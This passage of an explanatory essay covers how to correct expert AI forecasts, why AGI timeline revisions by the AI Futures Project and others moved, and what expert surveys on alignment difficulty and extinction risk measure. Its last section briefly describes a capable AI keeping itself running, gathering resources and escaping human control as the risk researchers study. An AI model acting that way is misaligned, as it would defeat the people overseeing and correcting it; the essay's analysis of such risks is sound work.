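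It is important to average experts' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities allows for either expert to be right. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, forecasts made by averaging the ends scored below 0.05 in 18, while those made by averaging the probabilities did so in only one.

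Asking experts to describe their uncertainty first improves even a single best guess. On the ground beef question, averaging 48 experts' medians gave 533 positive samples, while averaging their distributions and then taking the median gave a number close to the true 200. Over 570 questions, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions.

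Adamczewski's curve takes the median of the respondents' dates at each probability. Like averaging the ends of ranges, this leaves out much of their disagreement, which is a good reason to expect the curve to be too narrow. The usual HLMI curve averages the respondents' probabilities and is much wider.

Performance weights can't be calculated for ESPAI because the survey had no test questions of Cooke's kind. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts. AI benchmarks and company revenues could supply test questions for a future panel, but the calibration formula assumes independent answers, and one surprise in AI can change many of those results at once. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at answering precise questions about the next year or two may not carry over to questions about AGI.

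*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against questions with known answers a key unresolved challenge for estimates of AI risk. The participants also discussed using language models in place of experts, which would save money but leave the calibration problem unsolved. An expert's reputation cannot replace such test questions either. In the magazine *Resources*, Cooke writes that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

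### Widening the range

When test scores are missing, a reader can use a miss rate from another field. In the typical small set of physical constants, 14% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. A 98% range extends 2.33 stated standard deviations to each side. If errors follow a normal curve and the range contains the truth only 86% of the time, it extends only 1.48 true standard deviations. The true standard deviation is therefore 2.33/1.48, or about 1.6, times the stated one. In the worst set, 57% of the ranges missed, so the factor is about 4.1.

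Other records give other factors. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, note that people's 90% ranges can contain the truth as little as half the time. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study with a better result. Experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In this table, each factor multiplies the 0.69 of the lognormal curve:

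| Record | Stated and actual coverage | Factor | Middle 60% of dates | By 2030 | After 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 1 | 2051–2112 | 0.2% | 9% |
| AI Digest's one-year forecasts | 80%, 77% | 1.1 | 2050–2116 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Experts who rated their confidence last | 80%, 68% | 1.3 | 2047–2129 | 1.3% | 15% |
| Physical constants, typical small set | 98%, 86% | 1.6 | 2043–2148 | 3.6% | 20% |
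| Low end of studies of 90% ranges | 90%, 50% | 2.4 | 2035–2230 | 12% | 29% |
| Physical constants, worst set | 98%, 43% | 4.1 | 2028–2564 | 24% | 37% |

Widening the estimate's range raises the odds of both very early and very late arrival and leaves the median at 2073. People who argue that AI will come sooner because experts are overconfident are leaving out the added chance of late arrival, which someone who expects AI to take centuries could cite just as well.

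The probability of an early arrival still depends on how the distribution is fitted. With a separate sigma on each side, widening by a factor of 1.6 gives 6.5% by 2030 and 14% after 2150, instead of 3.6% and 20%. The choice of fit matters less at a factor of 4.1, where separate sigmas give 28% by 2030 and 34% after 2150, instead of 24% and 37%.

Stretching the whole curve may also be the wrong correction. The physicists Bailey studied judged their usual errors fairly well but rare, large ones badly. A Student's t distribution with ν = 3 matches this pattern. With the middle 60% of dates still at 2051–2112, it gives a 2.3% chance by 2030, ten times the uncorrected figure, and an 11% chance after 2150.

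Psychological evidence supports widening an expert's range somewhat. Soll and colleagues asked people about everyday quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The answer is uncertain because commuting times vary and because most people don't know exactly how they vary. People's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, which would be right for someone who had the census data. They knew they lacked such data but didn't spread their probabilities further to allow for this. A forecaster may similarly allow for good and bad luck in AI research but not for their own uncertainty about how fast the research usually moves.

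It is difficult to choose a widening factor. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 expert 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. An average factor would therefore be too small for some estimates and too large for others. The physics rates may not apply to AI. The population and energy forecasts that Shlyakhter studied missed by more than three assumed standard deviations about a third of the time, which under a normal curve implies a factor of about 3. The AI Digest forecasters' ranges needed almost no widening, but they looked only a year ahead.

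Some of the measured overconfidence may also come from how the studies were done. In the comments on *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, a LessWrong post, its author points out that most of the studies don't use a scoring method that rewards honest ranges. Without one, people may give a narrow range because it sounds more helpful. People give everyday ranges for the same reason, so a reader who wants to know the odds may still need to widen them.

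Events since the survey can test the largest factor, 4.1. The curve widened by that factor gives a 16% chance that machines could do all human work by the end of 2026, and they can't. Removing those dates and rescaling the rest lowers the chance that machines reach this point by 2030 from 24% to about 10%, and raises the chance that they reach it after 2150 to 44%. The same adjustment hardly changes the curve widened by 1.6, which gave only a 0.5% chance by the end of 2026.

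### Shifting the median

Widening the curve doesn't help much if an expert's errors nearly all run in one direction. Recent forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities were mostly too late, so there is a case for moving the median earlier. The natural way to do this with a lognormal curve is to divide all the waiting times by the same number. Halving them moves the median from 2073 to 2048. If the curve has already been widened by 1.6, the chance by 2030 rises from 3.6% to 12% and the chance after 2150 falls from 20% to 7%. A shift raises the odds on one side only, so it is a much stronger claim than widening and needs better evidence.

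*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives a reason to be cautious about correcting expert estimates. It uses a study of ice sheets in which 20 experts answered 16 test questions, and measures where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation, and differences between experts less than 2%. The experts were often wrong together, but in different directions on different questions. On one question, the true value lay at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts, while on another most of them guessed much too high.

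That experts' forecasts on benchmark questions were too late is only weak evidence that their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are too late, because HLMI also includes physical work, where progress has been slower than researchers expected. A reader who halves every forecast timeline because AI reached mathematics milestones early is assuming that robotics will also advance faster than expected.

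The errors may also reflect only two or three separate surprises. A standard formula reduces the correction when there is little evidence for it:

share of the shift to apply = n / (n + r)

Here n is the number of independent errors, and r is the variance of single errors divided by the variance of the true bias across fields or periods. If there were two independent errors, and single errors scattered twice as widely as biases, r would be 4 and only a third of the shift would be justified. If the errors pointed to halving the waiting times, one would instead divide them by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, and the median would move from 2073 to 2063. With the widened curve, the chance of arrival by 2030 becomes 5.6% and the chance of arrival after 2150 becomes 14%.

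The value of r is a guess, and using the full shift amounts to guessing that it is zero. Overcorrection is especially likely when the forecaster has noticed the same errors. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, so anyone who moves his later forecasts earlier because of errors in his older ones will correct for the same mistakes twice.

### Reserving probability for a wrong model

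Kelvin's range for the age of the Earth would have missed even if he had made it ten times as wide, because his model left out the flow of rock. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a correction for this kind of error. When a report calculates the probability of an event, it gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

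P = P(event | model right) × P(model right) + P(event | model wrong) × P(model wrong).

"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about catastrophes that experts call almost impossible, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from that possible flaw.

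The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. In a random sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

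Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing it into a theory, a model and a calculation. Predicting an asteroid's path, for example, requires a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies to include, and correct arithmetic. An AI forecast might start from the theory that computing power drives progress, add a model of how much computing power human-level work requires, and calculate a date. Someone who gives the theory, model and calculation a 95%, 85% and 99% chance of being adequate gets 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99, or about 80%, for the whole forecast.

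That leaves 20% for a wrong model. Suppose that in this case the reader gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2030 and another 25% after 2150. Applied to the original lognormal curve, the formula gives

P(by 2030) = 0.002 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 5%

and about 12% for arrival after 2150. The chance by 2030 is more than twenty times the uncorrected one, while the chance after 2150 has risen by only about a third. Ord and colleagues make the same point in general. The correction matters greatly when the original probability is tiny and hardly at all when it is moderate.

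They also consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. That is true of moderate probabilities, but if a model gives 0.2%, almost any other model will give more. By the same reasoning, the correction lowers a probability close to 100%. It applies equally to an expert who is 99% sure AGI will arrive by 2035 and to one who is 99% sure it won't.

The method is weak because its answer comes almost entirely from the reader's guess about the case where the model is wrong. If the reader gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2030 in that case instead of 25%, the total falls from 5% to 1.2%. Taking this figure from an actual rival model is better than inventing it. For a forecast that assumes steady progress, the rivals could include a model in which AI speeds up AI research and one in which progress stalls.

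A second, independent argument reduces the need for a reserve. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. Two AI forecasts that extend the same trend in computing power are not independent.

### Combining the corrections

The borrowed miss rates already include some errors from wrong models, since physicists' ranges often missed because of effects that nobody had thought of. A reader who has widened a curve should therefore reserve less for a wrong model. This table applies the corrections in turn, with a reserve of 10% instead of 20%:

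| Step | Median | By 2030 | After 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal fit | 2073 | 0.2% | 9% |
| Widen by 1.6 | 2073 | 3.6% | 20% |
| Apply a third of the shift | 2063 | 5.6% | 14% |
| Reserve 10% for a wrong model | about 2063 | 7.5% | 15% |

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Reasonable choices of factor, shift and reserve could put the chance of arrival by 2030 anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The original 0.2% is much harder to defend, because it depends on the fitted curve, the median and the stated spread all being right.

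The choice of survey question matters more than most of these corrections. Before any correction, a lognormal fitted in the same way to the usual HLMI curve, whose 20%, 50% and 80% points are at 8, 24 and 87 years, gives a 19% chance that HLMI arrives by 2030 and a 12% chance that it arrives after 2150. A reader should choose the question and the combined curve before correcting anything.

### When to leave an estimate alone

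The usual HLMI curve may not need widening. It averages the probabilities given by people who disagree strongly, and equal-weight averages like this were usually well calibrated in Cooke's studies. Widening it by a factor of 1.6 would raise the chance of HLMI by 2030 from 19% to 29%, partly because it would count the same disagreement twice.

Ranges based on past forecasting errors, such as those from the statistical models of energy costs, are different because they already include the correction that experts' ranges needed. Forecasters whose ranges have held up on many similar questions over similar periods are also an exception, because their own record is better evidence of how far to trust them than the record of nuclear physicists or business students.

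Widening an estimate unnecessarily throws away what the expert knows. Replacing a forecast of 0.2% with 24% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above about 12%, the midpoint between them. Replacing it with 3.6% improves the expected score if the true chance is above about 2%. A small correction therefore takes less evidence to justify than a large one, even for a reader who strongly suspects that the expert is overconfident.

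The correction often doesn't affect the decision. Widening the estimate leaves the 50% chance by 2073 unchanged, so someone choosing a policy for the 2070s can use that figure as it stands. But widening raises the chance of advanced AI by 2030 from 0.2% to 7.5%, which matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for it arriving that early.

None of these methods accounts for anything learned since the estimate was made. The ESPAI respondents answered in October 2023, before AI systems won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved hundreds of open research problems. If a newer estimate of similar quality exists, starting from it is usually better than correcting the old one.

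## What it shows when experts change their dates

Experts' newer estimates often differ a great deal from their older ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was December 2030. Ten months later, his group expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. A forecaster whose estimates change this much may be following the evidence closely or may have little idea of the date, and it takes many forecasts to tell which.

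### A test for changes of mind

Suppose an expert gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, but expects next month's news to leave her at 50%. She should say 50% now. A calibrated forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Her next change can still be more likely to go in one direction than the other. She might think there is a 90% chance that a quiet month will lower her estimate from 40% to 38%, and a 10% chance that a breakthrough will raise it to 58%. The weighted average is still 40%.

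Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right probability was. They add up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's probability and call the sum movement:

movement = (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + …

One measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster is calibrated, the squared changes in each forecast add up, on average over many forecasts, to the fall in p(1 − p).

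Two tosses of a fair coin show why. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of (1/4)², or 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of (1/4)² + (1/2)², or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

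When a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). If she updates correctly, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero. A positive average means she tends to drift back towards 50%, as people do when they overreact to news or forget older evidence. People who underreact, or who stick to their first opinion, produce a negative average.

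A forecaster who goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and then to 60% has a movement of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.43, which is the sum of her squared changes. She has changed her mind a lot and become less certain, since p(1 − p) has risen from 0.09 to 0.24.

One such path proves little, though. When an event with a 10% chance suddenly happens, as it should one time in ten, the jump to 100% alone is a movement of 0.81. A calibrated forecaster should swing up, down and up again between these particular levels less often, in at most about one forecast in 36. But someone who searches the records of fifty calibrated forecasters for such a swing may well find one. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only for collections of paths with a total movement of at least 3, which would take seven paths like this one.

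The researchers applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% too much on average, and people who changed theirs a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes.

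### Why a median date moves by itself

The rule covers the probability of an event by a fixed date, but most published revisions are to median dates. Suppose that in each year AGI has a 5% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. In 2026 the median is about 14 years away, in 2040. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the median is still about 14 years away, in 2044, although nobody has learned anything about how hard AGI is. The chance of AGI by 2040 has fallen from 51% to 40%. That doesn't break the rule, because there was also a 19% chance that AGI would arrive in those four years, which would have raised the probability to 100%.

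An expert who never changes a date has therefore usually become more optimistic. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Shane Legg has said since 2001 that human-level AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If he had spread that 50% evenly over the 27 years and learned only that AGI had not arrived, his estimate would have fallen to about 7% with two years left, so he needed a lot of encouraging news to stay at 50%.

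Medians can also exaggerate a small change of opinion. Someone may think AGI will either arrive before 2035 or hit an obstacle that delays it beyond 2060. If her probability of early arrival rises from 45% to 55%, her median moves more than 25 years earlier, but the squared change in her probability is only 0.01. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for expected values, which is that nobody can call any sequence of changes too erratic without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

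### Surveys and Metaculus

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people, including some of the most cited AI researchers, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median date is the first in this table, followed by those from ESPAI:

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
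|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 (their definition) | not asked |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

ESPAI asked different people about a harder milestone, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The jump from 2040 to 2061 therefore does not show that researchers lost confidence.

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although it should have moved later because HLMI had not arrived. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. On a lognormal curve through those two points, the median would have moved to about 2065 by 2022. The 2022 respondents were therefore slightly more optimistic about HLMI than the 2016 ones. Yet they put full automation of labour 26 years later than the 2016 respondents had, so it is hard to say which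 way the field's expectations had moved.

Both dates moved much earlier in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the previous survey. But each ESPAI survey uses a new sample, and the 2023 invitations went to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so some of the change may come from who answered.

Metaculus forecasts can change for the same reason, because people join and leave. In 2020, the site's median forecast put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the median was 2031. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that the median then moved to a later date during 2025. The post compares individual forecasters to avoid the effect of a changing crowd, though its author had to group the forecasts into four dates and guess at some of the ranges.

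LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can compare their answers over time. Its first survey did not ask for an AGI date, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the eighth survey's median of 2050. The question it repeated was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Many individual answers changed much more than these averages, with about 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

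### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its changes. These are the median AGI dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026):

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
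| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The earliest of these are reconstructions (in 2018, for example, Kokotajlo had given a 30% chance by 2040), and the exact milestone varied.

Both medians were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* appeared, because the two men's distributions had long tails of late dates. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, which made the group's change of mind look larger than it was.

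Dates moved later in 2025 for several reasons. In July Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and accounted for evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In August Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought progress might speed up much more than this, and a forecaster who expected a larger speedup can reasonably move a date later even when progress accelerates.

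The group then built a new model, which predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one did. Better modelling accounted for more of this change than new evidence did. In a breakdown of a five-year difference, about two years came from expecting AI to speed up its own development less, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Only about 0.6 years came from slower progress on the tasks used to measure AI. Such a correction is weak evidence about whether AI has slowed down, but it is a good reason to think the ranges given in April 2025 should have been wider. Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind by choosing a median more than a year later than the model's.

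Moving the median by two or three years is a small adjustment compared with the very wide ranges the two men gave in January 2026. Lifland's 80% range for an AI that could replace a company's programmers ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Kokotajlo also wrote on 30 December 2025 that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to be in that direction. Taken literally, this breaks the rule, because that day's forecast should have reflected whatever he already knew.

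In April, Kokotajlo did move his dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new models that had kept to the fast benchmark trend of the previous two years, and Anthropic's revenue, which was still growing about tenfold a year. In December he had said that continued growth in both would lead him to move his dates earlier, though he thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow. This is the best-supported revision in the series, but one part of it was less disciplined. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI able to replace programmers would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

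The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, but the question had also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. Only some of the authors had assumed this before. Kokotajlo was also struck that three extrapolation methods gave almost the same date, and became more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than he suggests, for much the same reason that agreement misled Birge.

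The largest change in dates came in November. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, including surveys of how much faster AI makes researchers, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had previously given superhuman AI researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

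They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also warned that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and said their explanation of why the old model had failed was highly preliminary. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check all of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

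In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers this revision and others made around the same time.

### Evidence, overreaction or imitation

How far an expert should revise a forecast depends on how much more likely the evidence was if the forecast event happens than if it doesn't. Raising the probability of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. METR's findings justify that increase only if they were six times as likely in a world where such AI arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't.

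*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives reasons to think they were not. Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, its staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI, but Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that losing its newer models and going back to GPT-5.2 would be as bad as losing 40% of headcount. That implies a gain of about 1.3 times, not counting whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, so this was a second revision within weeks.

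His strongest objection concerns what the report measured. The report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI that excels at research would soon surpass experts in everything else. People who expect a long delay between those two stages have little reason to change their dates for the second. The group's estimate of a 35–65% chance of AI that surpasses experts before 2028 therefore has weaker support than its forecast of superhuman AI researchers.

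Other people may have moved their dates so much in November because they had moved them too little before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some forecasters are overreacting, but argues that many should have revised months earlier, when the companies themselves were describing the acceleration. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which would happen about once in 32 times if each move were equally likely to go either way. The moves partly shared a cause, so this is only a hint that forecasters were revising too little. Todd's finding that most forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow is another.

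In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster could therefore change their dates too much after each new model release and too little after several years of steady progress.

Forecasters also influence one another. Lifland attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a researcher says his median estimate for superintelligence shifts between decades away and only a few years away depending on which colleagues he has been talking to. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that in 2025 nearly everyone it tracked moved their dates later, and that everyone who revised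 between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Forecasters would move together like this if they were responding to the same evidence or if they were imitating one another.

An expert can sensibly move towards a well-informed colleague's estimate, but the expert's agreement then no longer counts as a second opinion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments and Greenblatt for help with modelling. Davidson also moved to earlier dates in *Updates from METR report* (2026), and Lifland and colleagues used his simple model in their own forecast. All of them were reacting to one report about one company. Their revisions, and perhaps Sentinel's, should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

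Not every forecaster made the same change. FutureSearch's staff had contributed forecasts to *AI 2027* but expected a much slower path, and they took the events of 2025 as weak evidence for their own view.

The November revisions were probably in the right direction, since a speed-up that was very unlikely under the group's model now seems to be under way. The size of the revisions is much harder to defend, particularly for AI that beats experts at everything.

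### Questions to ask about a revision

1. Did the probability of arrival by a fixed date change, or only the median? If only the median moved later, work out how far it would have moved just because time had passed.
2. What did the forecaster observe that was new, and how likely had they thought it was?
3. Had they said beforehand that this observation would change their mind, and in which direction?
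4. How much of the change came from correcting the model, and how wide would the old range have had to be to allow for that mistake?
5. Are the milestone, the conditions and the people the same as before?
6. Is the move large compared with the old range?
7. Does the evidence concern the milestone itself or only an earlier step towards it?
8. Did other forecasters move because of the same report, or because of this forecaster?
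9. Do the forecaster's earlier revisions mostly run in one direction, or keep reversing? Either pattern needs many forecasts before it shows a fault.

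## Judging estimates of how hard alignment is

Estimates of alignment's difficulty are harder to check than forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because difficulty has no agreed unit and a clear failure would come too late to help. Researchers also disagree about what alignment is, and *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three meanings in research papers. For some researchers, aligning a model means getting it to do the tasks people give it, so a model that invents fewer facts is better aligned. Others judge the effect on society. A system that recommends videos may get the clicks its designers wanted and still count as misaligned if it makes people more hostile to each other. A third group wants to stop very capable future systems from pursuing harmful goals and escaping human control.

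Making AI models reliable and preventing an AI takeover are aims that can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable but also more competent, and people who fear a takeover may object to that unless extra safeguards come with it. One researcher, thinking of reliability, can therefore truthfully say that alignment is going well while another, thinking of takeover, says that the field is nowhere near ready. Most public arguments about how hard alignment is concern takeover, but survey questions seldom make this clear.

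### Harder than other problems in AI

The 2023 ESPAI, which about 15% of the invited researchers answered, asked about difficulty directly. Respondents first read a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. A capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources in order to achieve its objective, and it may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme. As in the story of King Midas, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of about 1,300 people:

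| Compared with other problems in AI | Much more | More | About the same | Less | Much less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is this problem? | 21% | 36% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| How valuable is it to work on today? | 9% | 22% | 39% | 22% | 8% |

In the survey, 57% of respondents thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Yet only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but these answers are compatible. Someone may think the problem is real but that useful work has to wait until advanced AI is closer, or that the problem is so hard that more work would achieve little.

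"Harder than other problems in AI" is also a weak measure, because it depends on how hard the other problems are, and AI researchers have badly misjudged some of those. For example, AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics decades earlier than they expected. A problem harder than those could take anywhere from five years to fifty.

### What a 5% chance of extinction measures

Newspapers usually report the survey's questions on extinction instead. There were three versions, and each respondent received one of them at random. Grace and colleagues also report how many people gave a probability of at least 10%:

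| Respondents gave the probability of | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, 10% rather than 5%. The doubling exaggerates the inconsistency, because most people answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. That share was 47% for extinction from AI in general and 51% for extinction through loss of control. The means differ by about three percentage points, which is still more than chance would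 easily explain.

Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% when people considered extinction or disempowerment alone. The lower figure is odd, because "extremely bad" is a broader category and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. It was probably lower because they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

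None of these numbers measures how hard alignment is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), and that each estimate combines views on timing, alignment, government and the ways AI could fail. One researcher may say 5% because alignment looks easy, another because AI that powerful seems very far off, and a third because they are sure governments will step in. The general wording also includes people deliberately using AI to kill everyone, in which case the AI might be doing what its users intend.

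Grace acknowledges that which disaster respondents had in mind is also unclear. The question's wording combines extinction with disempowerment, and some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction. A headline about the "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely respondents thought extinction was.

A survey that varied the assumed effort shows how much it matters. For Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If they adopted practical safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts' view of the technology was the same in both cases. (Their catastrophes were also much smaller than extinction,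 since a loss of $100 billion was enough.)

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and gave their answer as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*). For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

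These people were members of the public, and nobody has reported the same test on AI researchers or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples at once, and most of the examples were very unlikely events, so it doesn't show that the smaller number is what people really believe.

Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a far smaller number. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as a way of writing "almost impossible". Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. These are good arguments against rounding error, but many respondents may still have had no number in mind until they were asked.

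How people understand a risk depends partly on whether it is given as a percentage or a frequency. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies can be clearer than percentages for risks below 1%, but people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. The paper suggests giving a risk in more than one format. An expert who stands by a 5% estimate after restating it as "50 times in 1,000" has at least reconsidered it.

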